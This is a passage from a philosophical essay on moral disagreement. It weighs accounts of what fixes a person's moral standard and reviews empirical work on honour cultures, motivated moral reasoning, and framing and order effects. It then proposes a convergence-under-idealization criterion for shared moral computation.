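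One of the first replies to MacAskill was that this indeterminacy affects other decision theories too. It also arises outside Yudkowsky's metaethics, because anyone who says that Bob got it wrong by his own standard has to explain what makes that standard his.

### What Bob would correct

In 2008, one reader replied to Chappell that a person who has miscalculated will calculate correctly once someone shows him the mistake, while a person with a different computation won't. On this account, Bob's dispositions to correct himself determine his standard. Suppose a friend points out that his brother's lie is just like the ones he condemns. Bob's verdict was an error if he withdraws it, but an exception if he says "Of course it's different, he's my brother".

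This is how we treat the forgotten carry in multiplication, and it appeals only to facts about Bob. But not every change of mind is a correction. Bob might revise his sober verdicts when he is drunk, or abandon a sound one because a clever salesman wore him down. We therefore need to list the good conditions for reconsidering. It would be circular to define them as the conditions in which Bob gets it right, and any other list needs a defence. Chappell also worried that the order in which Bob heard the arguments could change what he concluded.

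Now suppose Bob agrees that being his brother makes no difference and that the lie was like all the others, but he still says it was fine, and no argument will ever change his mind. On this account he isn't mistaken, because the contradiction is now part of his standard and he is applying it perfectly. Chappell found this implication worrying, and I think most people would too.

Chappell still counts Bob as wrong, because he thinks there are brute facts about what is reasonable. A commenter named Carl objected that this only moves the problem, since Chappell had no compelling reason to prefer his own notion of reasonableness to anyone else's. Chappell replied that explanation has to stop somewhere. Perhaps it does, but if two people disagree about what is reasonable, his answer gives an observer no way to tell who is right.

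A defender of the self-correction account could point out that Bob objects to this kind of contradiction in other people's reasoning, and fixes it in his own reasoning about everything except his brother. If those dispositions count for more than one refusal, he is wrong by his own standard. But then something besides his dispositions has to determine which of them count for more.

### What moral judgment evolved to do

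Biology seems to offer a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone would admit. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. Pumping is therefore the heart's *proper function*, and a heart that can't pump is defective. The philosopher Ruth Millikan used this idea to explain how words and thoughts get their meaning. Applied to morality, the idea implies that the standard for moral judgment is whatever it did in our ancestors that explains why we inherited it.

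Suppose it spread because it held everyone in a group to the same rules. Then Bob's verdict about his brother is a malfunction even if he never agrees that it is, just as a patient's heart can be failing even if the patient doesn't believe it. This account handles stubborn error better than the self-correction account does. It also makes the unity claim very easy to defend, since all humans share most of their evolutionary history.

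But if moral judgment spread because it led people to protect their relatives, then Bob is right about his brother, and the neighbour who condemns all liars equally has the defect. A discovery about prehistory seems unlikely to settle their argument, because neither man was asking what helped his ancestors to have children. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related proposal, to treat apparently irrational behaviour as the best use of limited brainpower in an ancestral environment. They object that it assumes human goals roughly match evolution's, which they think is certainly false.

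This came up in the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* too. Larry D'Anna wrote that gay people are defective in evolutionary terms, though not in moral ones, and compared them to a fox that restrains its own breeding. Virge replied, I think correctly, that the evolutionary standard for a defect is irrelevant to differences in people's moral computations.

Evolution also can't rule out quong. None of our ancestors had to judge an act that affected more than ten billion people, so a faculty that tracked wrongness and one that tracked quongness would have served them equally well.

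### The most useful interpretation

We could instead say that Bob runs whichever computation gives the most useful account of him. For the calculator hit by a cosmic ray, saying that it multiplies but something went wrong is more useful than positing a special rule for 19 times 103, because the owner can then work out what to expect next time and what to repair.

Kripke's response to the sceptic, on Wittgenstein's behalf, also relies on other people. He accepts that no fact about the woman considered alone makes "plus" mean addition. Instead, he says we judge that someone means what we mean by a word when her use of it agrees with ours. *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains this with the example of "green". Sally's friends don't use the concept quong, so they take her to mean wrong.

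The reversed pair predicts everything Bob does, so a useful account has to do more than predict accurately. A friend who wants to help Bob get what he values has to choose between the two accounts, because one implies helping him keep his promises and the other implies helping him break them. To choose sensibly, the friend has to assume that people mostly pursue what they value. That assumption is reasonable, but he can't learn it from watching Bob.

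On this account, stubborn Bob can be wrong. He agrees with his neighbours about many other lies and accepts their reasons. It therefore makes more sense to say that he shares their standard but has a blind spot about his brother than to say that his moral code makes an exception for one person. If he also excuses his cousins, his workmates and everyone at his church, it eventually makes more sense to say that he puts loyalty first, and then he isn't making a mistake by his own standard. This change needn't happen at a precise point.

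Whether to treat Bob's exception as an error or as part of his standard also depends on what the interpreter wants. An interpreter who has to predict what Bob will say at his brother's trial should include the exception in the standard, while one who hopes to change Bob's mind will do better to treat it as a mistake.

I think this is closest to how people decide whether someone is stubbornly wrong or has different values. But it makes the unity claim depend partly on the interpreter. An interpreter who starts by assuming that strangers share his standard will count more of their odd verdicts as errors, and so find more agreement, than one who doesn't.

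## Separating factual disagreement from a difference in values

Bob's factual mistakes should be easier to handle than his blind spot about his brother, because an observer can ask him to imagine different facts. Suppose Bob supports the death penalty because he thinks it prevents murders, and Sally opposes it because she thinks it prevents none. In the *conditional test*, each says what they would judge if the other's factual beliefs were true. If Bob would then oppose the death penalty and Sally would support it, they disagree only about whether executions prevent murders. If Bob would still support it because he thinks murderers deserve to die, correcting the facts may not end their disagreement.

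Write V_Bob(f) for Bob's verdict when he takes the facts to be f, and V_Sally(f) for hers. If b stands for Bob's factual beliefs and s for Sally's, they disagree at present because V_Bob(b) ≠ V_Sally(s). The facts account for the whole disagreement if

V_Bob(s) = V_Sally(s) and V_Sally(b) = V_Bob(b).

One equation can hold without the other. Suppose Bob believes that executions prevent murders and Sally doesn't. If Sally would support executions only if they prevented murders, while Bob would support them either way, they agree given his beliefs but not given hers. Whether anyone notices that their values differ depends on who is right about deterrence.

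The test works best with beliefs that both parties can describe without moral words. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, lists whether a fetus is a person among the non-moral questions that can divide people. But some people use "person" to mean a being it is wrong to kill. If Sally is one of them, asking her to suppose that a fetus is a person comes close to telling her what to conclude.

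In 1991, the developmental psychologist Cecilia Wainryb studied informational assumptions, her term for beliefs about how the world works that bear on a moral verdict, such as whether spanking teaches a child anything. She found that people often changed their verdict on an act when she asked them to suppose a different fact.

People can only predict how they would judge if they knew the facts, so it helps to test what happens when they learn them. In *Research findings can change attitudes about corporal punishment*, Holden, Brown, Baldwin and colleagues (2014) ran two randomized experiments in which adults read briefly about research on the behaviour problems that corporal punishment causes. Their attitudes towards it became less favourable in both experiments (effect size .40), and their intention to spank fell in the first (effect size .37). These are small to medium effects. People who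 didn't change their minds may value punishment for its own sake, or they may have doubted the research.

### Probability times badness

Verdicts alone can't show whether two people share values, even when they agree. Suppose two judges each multiply the probability that an act will cause a harm by how bad they think the harm is, and condemn the act if the result exceeds 8. The first judge puts the probability at 0.2 and the badness at 50. The second puts the probability at 0.5 and the badness at 20. Both get 10, so both condemn the act.

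Then a reliable expert tells them that the probability is 0.3. The first judge now calculates 0.3 × 50 = 15 and still condemns the act, but the second calculates 0.3 × 20 = 6 and permits it. Correcting their factual errors has created a disagreement, though a correction can also end one. If both judges put the badness at 20 but one estimates the probability at 0.2 and the other at 0.5, they get 4 and 10 and disagree, but they will agree once they accept the same probability.

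The conditional test shows the difference between the original two judges only if an observer questions both. Given the second judge's probability of 0.5, the first reaches 25 and still condemns the act, so her answer doesn't reveal the difference. Given the first judge's probability of 0.2, the second reaches 4 and permits it. An observer would do better to vary the probability to find where each judge switches. The first condemns the act when the probability is above 8/50 = 0.16, and the second when it is above 8/20 = 0.4. Given the same probability, they disagree if it falls between those figures and agree otherwise.

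We still can't tell from this switching point how bad a judge thinks the harm is. A judge who puts the badness at 25 and condemns anything above 4 also switches at 0.16. If her figure for every other harm is also half the first judge's, the two will give the same verdicts in every case and differ only in their units.

Predicting another person's verdict requires considering both what they know and how much weight they give each fact. Dixon and Moore (1990), in *The Development of Perspective Taking*, treated these as two separate parts of understanding another point of view. They studied both in preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders, using stories about a little boy who does something wrong. The distinction is clear when an experimenter writes the story, but people in real disputes rarely say how probable or how bad they think something is, so an observer has to infer both.

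### Birds on a string

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that differences in factual belief couldn't explain. Anthropologists had described many societies with strikingly different moral outlooks, but their reports often did little to show how much of the difference came from religious or cosmological beliefs. So Brandt did his own study of the Hopi people of the American Southwest, published in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes his findings about their treatment of animals.

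Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One man told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that might explain this, but his informants didn't believe that animals were insensitive to pain or that they would be rewarded in an afterlife for suffering. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude" towards animal suffering.

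Brandt's evidence is better than most because he checked for rival explanations, but he could only check the ones he thought of. Another possible explanation is that people can agree on a fact without having it equally clearly in mind. The man in Yudkowsky's example who saw nothing wrong with whipping a slave already knew that whipping hurts, and he changed his mind only when he imagined himself in the slave's place. Similarly, a Hopi adult might know that the birds suffer but rarely picture it. To rule this out, Brandt would have needed to know what his informants thought after vividly picturing the birds' suffering.

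Michele Moody-Adams made a more sweeping objection. She argued that practices and statements have meanings peculiar to their culture, so an outsider can't be certain that people from two cultures who seem to disagree are talking about the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that if observation and interviews are this unreliable, they can't support claims of agreement either. This reply is fair. A defender of the unity claim who dismisses Brandt's evidence on these grounds would also have to dismiss surveys in which distant cultures give the same answers.

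### Insults and honour

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen found a difference between people who share a country and a language. They argued in 1996 that a *culture of honour* survives among white southerners in the United States. In such a culture, a man who tolerates an insult looks weak, so he has to make the other man take it back or punish him. Nisbett and Cohen traced this culture to settlers from remote parts of Britain who had lived by herding. Herds, unlike fields, can be stolen, and where the state did little to stop thieves, a man needed a reputation for hitting back.

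In surveys, white southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to affronts, and to say that a man who didn't respond violently was "not much of a man". White southern men were much more likely than white men elsewhere to be involved in killings that grew out of arguments, but no more likely to be involved in killings during robberies and other serious crimes.

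Nisbett and Cohen also sent letters to hundreds of employers across the country, supposedly from a hardworking 27-year-old in Michigan who was looking for a job. In one version, he admitted a conviction for manslaughter. He had killed a man in a fight after the man announced in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, laughed at him and challenged him to step outside. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, those from southern employers were significantly more cooperative and sympathetic about the manslaughter than those from northern employers. Replies about the theft didn't differ by region, so southerners weren't simply kinder to people with criminal records.

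For a laboratory experiment, they recruited white male students at the University of Michigan from both regions. A man working for the experimenters bumped into some of the students in a narrow corridor and called them an "asshole". Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85% in the insulted southerners, compared with about 40% in southerners whom nobody had insulted. Testosterone rose by about 14%, compared with about 4%. Among northerners, the insult made little difference to either hormone. The hormone results are weak evidence about values, because a man can be furious at an insult and still think it would be wrong to throw a punch. The survey answers are much more direct evidence of what people think is justified.

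In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used this research to argue against *moral realists*, who think there are objective moral facts that people can discover. Many realists expect that most moral disagreement would disappear if everyone were rational, impartial and fully informed. Doris and Plakias replied that northerners and southerners agree about what counts as an insult and don't seem to differ in any relevant religious belief. They also didn't see how southerners' economic interests "are served by being quick on the draw" (quoted in Fitzpatrick). If no such factor explains the disagreement, they argued, it would probably survive in ideal conditions.

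Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser doubted that this was a moral disagreement. They pointed out that people can disapprove of the same act more or less strongly. Brian Leiter raised a similar doubt, suggesting that southerners may only be more willing to forgive. The letters can be read this way. One southern employer called the killing an unfortunate incident that shouldn't count against the applicant, which is generous but doesn't imply that the killing was permissible. The surveys are harder to read this way, because calling violence "extremely justified" goes well beyond forgiving it.

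The honour case may also involve a factual disagreement. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) describes Nisbett and Cohen's account, on which honour norms work as a deterrent. Suppose a southerner and a northerner agree about what was said in the bar, but the southerner thinks a man who ignores the insult will be treated worse later and the northerner thinks he won't. To apply the conditional test, we would ask the southerner whether violence would still be justified if ignoring insults carried no such risk, and the northerner whether it would be justified if ignoring them did. Researchers didn't ask these questions in any of the studies described here. Many southerners might answer that a man should defend his honour anyway, which would be much better evidence of a difference in values than the letters.

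Partiality is a less convincing explanation, because the southern employers were considering a stranger from Michigan and had nothing obvious to gain by excusing him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that southerners would presumably apply the same rule to anyone in the same position.

People who share a principle sometimes reach different verdicts because they live in different conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of polygamy, which two societies might judge differently while accepting the same basic principles. Similarly, retaliation might be the only protection for a herder with no police to call. But the employers lived in a South with police and very little herding, so the herder's conditions explain where their attitude came from better than why they still held it.

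Fraser and Hauser thought that a study by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser (2010) gave better evidence of moral disagreement. Rural Maya people in the Mexican state of Chiapas did not judge harmful actions to be worse than failures to act that caused the same harm, while urban Maya people nearby and Western internet users judged the actions substantially worse. Because the harms were identical, a disagreement about how much damage each choice did can't easily explain this difference. Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared eight small-scale societies with two Western ones and found that an agent's intentions strongly affected moral judgments in some of them, including both Western ones, but had little or no effect in others.

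Doris and his colleagues also reported an unpublished study that came closer to controlling for factual beliefs. Chinese undergraduates and American undergraduates of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, and the Chinese students tended to say it was right. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their answers about whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

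Those questions rule out some obvious factual explanations but leave others open. The students might have disagreed, for example, about whether the deception would be discovered or whether the real murderer would kill again. Fitzpatrick points out that the Chinese students also tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment, which suggests they thought he had been wronged. He interprets the result as showing that both groups value individual liberty and communal harmony but disagree about how to trade one off against the other. If he is right, their values still differ, as do those of two judges when one puts the badness of a harm at 50 and the other at 20.

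### When the verdict comes first

Verdicts can also shape factual beliefs. Bob might support executions because he believes they prevent murders, or he might support them first and come to believe they prevent murders because this fits his verdict. Liu and Ditto (2013) argue in *What Dilemma?* that people often do the latter. Someone who thinks an act is wrong in itself but has good consequences faces a conflict, and can resolve it by deciding that the consequences aren't so good.

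Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research using embryos, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. They asked how moral each policy was regardless of its consequences, and then what consequences people expected. On all four issues, the more immoral a policy seemed to people in itself, the more costs and the fewer benefits they expected from it. The pattern was similar in the footbridge dilemma, where pushing a large man in front of a trolley would save several other people. People who thought pushing him was wrong also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley, and that he would feel more pain.

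These correlations don't show which belief came first. A person who opposes executions because she thinks they are useless would also fit the pattern, even though Liu and Ditto asked her to set consequences aside. The correlations also don't prove that anyone was irrational. *The Intersection of Moral Psychology & Belief Formation* argues that researchers can call a belief biased only if they show that it departs systematically from a clearly specified standard of good reasoning.

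Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment, described in Liu, Wojcik and Ditto's *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. They measured people's moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after each person read an essay arguing that executions are either moral or immoral in themselves. Neither essay mentioned costs or benefits. The essays shifted people's moral views in the intended direction and also changed their factual beliefs. People who read the essay against executions became more inclined to think that executions kill innocent people and fail to prevent crime. Those who read the essay defending them came to expect more benefits and fewer costs.

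The essays changed these two groups' moral views without telling them anything about crime, so their moral disagreement led them to disagree about whether executions prevent crime. An observer who met them only after they had read the essays might have concluded instead that the factual disagreement explained part of the moral one. Surveys that measure factual and moral beliefs at the same time, on subjects that people already care about, are all open to this mistake.

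The conditional test helps here if people can suppose what the observer asks them to. If someone would oppose executions even if they prevented many murders, her opposition doesn't depend on believing that they prevent none. But the footbridge results suggest that people carry their doubts into imaginary cases. Someone who thinks the large man won't stop the trolley is judging a different case from the one in the question, so her verdict may look like a difference in values when it partly reflects a different estimate. The arithmetic becomes unreliable too. If a judge condemns an act and puts the probability of harm at 0.5, an observer who knows her threshold is 8 will infer that she puts the badness above 16. But the observer can't tell how bad she thinks the harm is if she condemned the act on principle and picked the probability afterwards.

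Later research also suggests that moral views shape factual beliefs. Ames and Lee (2015) had people read about a terrorist plot that interrogators foiled using both coerced and freely given information. Participants who found harsh interrogation morally acceptable thought the coerced information was more valuable than the freely given information. Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, in *What is right is right*, use the word *factualization* for building factual-sounding justifications for moral evaluations, and argue that social reinforcement then helps spread the resulting beliefs. Factual beliefs also appear to influence moral verdicts, since the spanking experiments changed people's attitudes by giving them research findings.

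Some people may not regard such beliefs as mistakes. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence didn't support. Suppose Bob thinks a good brother should believe in his brother's innocence, even against the evidence. Most accounts of idealization include full information, which would then take away a belief that Bob thinks he morally ought to keep.

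## Framing and order effects in moral judgment

Two people who believe the same facts may still reach different verdicts because of a *framing effect*, where the wording of a case changes the verdict, or an *order effect*, where the order in which someone considers several cases changes it. If Bob and Sally disagree for one of these reasons, each of them might have disagreed just as much with their own verdict on another day. An observer who wants to compare their moral computations has to remove these effects first, and the result can depend on how the observer removes them.

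### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes. The sure programme would save 200 people. The gamble had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure programme. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would die. The gamble had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

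Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment didn't catch anyone changing his mind. But if the two groups were alike, we can work out how many people must be disposed to. Let *a* be the share of people who would choose the sure programme under both wordings, *b* the share who would choose it only under the "saved" wording, and *c* the share who would choose it only under the "die" wording. Then

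a + b = 72% and a + c = 22%, so b − c = 50%.

Since c can't be negative, b is at least 50%. At least half of these people would answer differently under the other wording. The full share of switchers is b + c, or 50% + 2c, and c could be as high as 22%, so the figures are compatible with anything from 50% to 94%. (With groups this small, the 50-point gap could itself be off by about ten points either way.)

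Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each additional gain or loss counts for less than the one before. Square roots roughly illustrate the effect. Someone who reads about lives saved starts from 600 deaths and counts gains, so the sure programme is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, more than the gamble's ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2. Someone who reads about deaths follows the same procedure from a different starting point, zero deaths, and counts losses. The sure programme's loss is then √400 = 20 and the gamble's is ⅔ × √600 ≈ 16.3, so this person prefers the gamble.

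This is a problem for extensional sameness. If the inputs are cases, a person who switches verdicts isn't computing a function, because he returns two verdicts for one case. If the inputs are descriptions of cases, he is computing a function that treats 200 saved out of 600 and 400 dead out of 600 as different situations. Few people would accept that as their moral standard. Tversky and Kahneman think people generally want their preferences not to depend on the frame, which is a good reason to count framing effects as performance errors.

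### Trolleys in a different order

Most research on order effects uses trolley cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley.

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, presented sets of dilemmas in opposite orders. One set combined the switch case with two medical cases, in which saving five dying people meant killing a healthy person by scanning his brain or removing his organs. People rated their agreement with each act from −5 to +5. In a reanalysis, *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) reports that agreement with diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 when the switch case came first but 1.5 when it followed the medical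 cases, whose ratings hardly changed. The difference in the switch case only just reached significance, and Petrinovich and O'Neill's own test had found no significant order effect in this set. The effect was clearer in a set containing only trolley cases.

Wiegmann and colleagues noticed that order effects mostly run in one direction. People are less likely to call an act acceptable if they have just condemned a different one, but order has little effect on their condemnations. In a 2008 study by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged it first, and 78% when they judged the footbridge case first. For pushing the man, the figures were 46% and 48%.

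Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found order effects of similar size in philosophers and in two comparison groups. This is evidence against the "expertise defense", described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, which holds that findings about laypeople don't carry over to trained philosophers. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effects. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of them to reflect on each case and consider other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

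Neither philosophical training nor reflection detectably changed the size of the effects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), diverting the trolley averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. When it came first, 24% of people rated it the same as pushing the man, compared with 45% when it came second. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's versions of the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about deaths and 32% when they read about lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of non-philosophers. These differences imply that at least 47% of philosophers and 40% of non-philosophers would have answered differently under the other wording. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues did no better.

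### How often people change their verdicts

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) collected published results on moral judgment, including order effects. She treated the gap between conditions as the chance that a person's verdict depends on the frame. The gap averaged about 20 percentage points among the significant effects, so she concluded that about 80% of the judgments would have stayed the same under a different frame. She thought this might be reliable enough.

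But the gap gives only the minimum number of switchers, since people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. For example, Tversky and Kahneman gave 205 people two descriptions of the same choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. When the choice was described as a two-stage game, 112 people preferred the chance of $30, but only 50 did when it was described plainly. The gap is 62 people, or 30%, but 83 people switched in one direction and 21 in the other, so 104 people, or 51%, gave inconsistent answers.

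In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that experiments in which each person sees only one frame can't accurately estimate how much framing affects moral judgment. They tested four kinds of moral framing effect by having the same people judge under both frames, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

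Even with this design, some of the people who switch might have switched if they had read exactly the same words twice. The 21 people who went against the trend in the money problem may be examples. A *test-retest study* measures this by giving the same people the same case, in the same words, on separate occasions. It also gives a benchmark for comparing two people. Suppose Bob and Sally share a standard, but each departs from it at random in one case out of ten, and every verdict is either "permitted" or "forbidden". Bob will agree with his own earlier verdict 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and with Sally's equally often. Disagreement with her in 18% of cases would therefore be no evidence that their standards differ, but it would be evidence if he agreed with himself 98% of the time.

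The largest estimate of framing effects comes from *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves et al., 2021), which combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The experiments compared positive wordings, such as lives saved, with negative ones, such as lives lost. When different people saw each wording, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for the tendency of journals to publish larger effects. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 could mean that 60% of people approve of an act under one wording and 40% under the other. An effect of 0.22 would mean a split closer to 54% and 46%.

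These averages are weaker evidence about moral judgment in general than the number of participants suggests, because more than four-fifths of the effects from experiments of this kind came from the disease problem or close variants of it. Demaree-Cotton had left out the original disease experiment because asking which programme someone favours isn't the same as asking which is right. She also expected weaker framing effects on topics where people have strong opinions, such as the torture of children, though she granted that this needed testing. However, counting changed verdicts misses changes in how strongly people hold them. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that such changes are a problem for moral philosophy even if verdicts are fairly stable. They would also matter to anyone comparing how much weight two people give to a consideration.

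### Four ways to remove a frame

Suppose Sally rates the sure programme from −5 to +5, with positive numbers meaning that officials ought to choose it and negative numbers meaning that they ought to choose the gamble. She gives it +4 under the "saved" wording and −2 under the "die" wording. Bob gives it +1 under both. An observer who wants to know Sally's underlying verdict has at least four options.

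The observer could average Sally's ratings, which gives +1, the same as Bob's. But the average depends on which wordings he includes. If he adds one that describes the sure programme as letting 400 people die, and Sally rates it −5, her average falls to −1 and she now counts as favouring the gamble. He also has to decide whether this changes only the wording, since some people think letting someone die is morally different from failing to save them. Demaree-Cotton raises a similar doubt about experiments that replace "John" with "you" in a trolley case. In one, 90% of people said John may kill one person to save five, but only 65% said they themselves may. She thinks people could reasonably treat these as different cases, because they know more about their own motives and abilities than about John's.

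He could show her both wordings together. Suppose she sees that they describe the same programmes and gives a rating of 0, meaning that officials may choose either. Comparison sometimes shows people which option is better. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 73% of people made a pair of choices that was plainly worse than another available pair, but when a new group of 86 saw each pair added up, all of them chose the better one. In the disease problem, though, Tversky and Kahneman say it isn't obvious which preference people should give up. Showing the wordings one after the other also introduces order effects. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, people who had already answered under the opposite wording split more evenly between the two programmes.

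Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You’re Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, found that people give more consistent verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases when they consider both at the same time. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because the two cases differ in a way that many people think matters, unlike the two wordings of the disease problem, which describe a single case. Someone who gives both cases the same verdict for the sake of consistency may be abandoning a distinction that is part of her standard.

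A stricter observer could keep only the verdicts that stay the same in every frame. Sally then has no verdict on the disease problem, while Bob still favours the sure programme. The more frames the observer tries, the fewer verdicts will be left. If each frame had an independent 20% chance of changing a verdict, only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of verdicts would stay the same across five frames, though Demaree-Cotton points out that nobody knew whether frames act independently. If Wiegmann and colleagues are right about the direction of order effects, this method would also keep condemnations and discard permissions, making people look stricter and more alike than they are.

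Finally, he could ask Sally which frame she endorses. She might say that the "die" wording is the honest one, because the other makes it easy to forget the 400. Her verdict would then be −2, which favours the gamble.

| Method | Sally | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two wordings | Sure programme | Sure programme |
| Both wordings together | Either programme | Sure programme |
| Only what survives every wording | No verdict | Sure programme |
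| The wording she or he endorses | Gamble | Sure programme |

Sally and Bob agree under the first method and contradict each other under the last, even though neither of them has changed. Averaging makes sense for predicting Sally's answer when we don't know how she will be asked. Asking what she endorses makes more sense if framing effects are performance errors, but her endorsement may depend on framing too. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether harming one person to help several is better or worse when done face to face than when done less personally. Among those who had read about dropping a man through a trapdoor, 32% said "better", compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing him.

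Alternatively, Sally may have no view about the disease problem apart from her reactions to particular descriptions. In that case, each of the four methods gives her a new verdict rather than uncovering one she already had.

### Learning from the previous case

All four methods treat the effect as something to remove, but Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood have argued that some order effects are reasonable updating. Someone who judges the footbridge case first may come to think that sacrificing a person is worse than she had realized. If she then judges the switch case more harshly, she has learned something, and averaging that verdict with the one she would have given before considering the footbridge case would discard part of what she learned.

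This fits the design of the experiments, because only the people who judge the switch case second have already thought about the footbridge case. Updating could also explain why the effect mostly runs in one direction, if people learn more from the footbridge case than from the switch case.

A better test is to ask everyone the same question after they have seen all the cases. If both groups have learned the same things, the order should no longer matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a similar test. They asked participants about the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen the side-effect cases first, compared with 46% if they had first seen the cases of killing as a means. That result is some evidence against Horne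 and Livengood's view. But in 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, not a significant difference, so the evidence is mixed.

The philosophers' expertise is a bigger difficulty for the updating account. In the 2015 study, 77% of them already knew about trolley problems and double effect. They had little to learn from reading the footbridge case again, yet order affected them as much as it affected anyone else. Horne and Livengood's defenders could say that the case reminded these philosophers of a consideration they already accepted. Responding to a reminder is reasonable, but a philosopher whose verdict depends on what she read a minute ago hasn't settled how much that consideration should count.

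David Mandel offers a similar defence of framing effects. He suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, they are judging two different cases and may not be making a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then show the same pattern when they see a wording second, which they don't, and that experts should know the numbers are meant to be exact.

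### Sharing a weakness

Different groups of people seem to be about equally susceptible to frames. Philosophers resembled other academics, and McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between students (0.52) and non-students (0.46), or between people tested online and in person. A defender of the unity claim could take this as a sign of a shared mental process. Shared mistakes can be better evidence of a shared procedure than shared correct answers. For example, two pupils who both answer 1937 to 19 × 103 have probably dropped the same carry, whereas two who answer 1957 could have used any correct method.

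The argument has some force, but equal averages don't show that individuals are alike. As Demaree-Cotton points out, a 20% effect could mean that everyone's verdict depends on the frame a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are always swayed and the rest never are. Two groups could therefore have the same average for different reasons. The samples are also too narrow to represent humanity. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, 98% of participants were American.

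Even a universal framing effect might not come from the moral part of the mind. Tversky and Kahneman use the same curve for gains and losses to explain choices about money and choices about the disease. A paperclip maximizer built with that curve would take the sure option if it was described as saving 200 of 600 paperclips, but gamble if the same option was described as destroying 400. It would show the human framing effect without sharing any human values. Most defenders of the unity claim would presumably want to call framing effects performance errors when people disagree, and if they are errors of that kind, they lie outside the moral computation. A defender can still argue that people who process gains and losses alike probably process moral considerations alike, but that is a guess about one part of the mind based on another.

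Stable intuitions about what is morally relevant would be more direct evidence. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* describes a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about whether certain features of a case are morally relevant. If this holds more widely, rewording a case may change how much a consideration influences Sally's verdict without changing whether she thinks it is relevant.

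## Agreement after idealization as the test

An observer who corrected Bob's factual beliefs, removed his slips and settled on a way of handling frames would have done much of the work of idealizing him. Let I be an idealization, which turns a judge A into an improved judge I(A). The convergence criterion is then:

A and B run the same moral computation if and only if I(A) and I(B) give the same verdict on every case.

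This test applies extensional sameness to the improved judges, and it gives the right result for the three people told to "combine" 19 and 103. If the idealization I consists of rereading the numbers and rechecking every step, the two who slipped will both reach 1957, while the one who took "combine" to mean "add" will still answer 122. So only the two who slipped count as running the same computation.

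If I always produces the same improved judge from a given judge, the criterion also avoids the chains that caused trouble for sorting methods, because A matches C whenever A matches B and B matches C. This holds only for exact agreement. If 99% agreement were enough, A could differ from B on one case in a hundred and B from C on another, leaving A and C with 98% agreement. But exact agreement is a strict requirement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly all idealized humans might want not to become paperclips and still disagree about pizza toppings. A defender can leave pizza out of the list of cases, or claim only that Bob and Sally run the same computation about murder.

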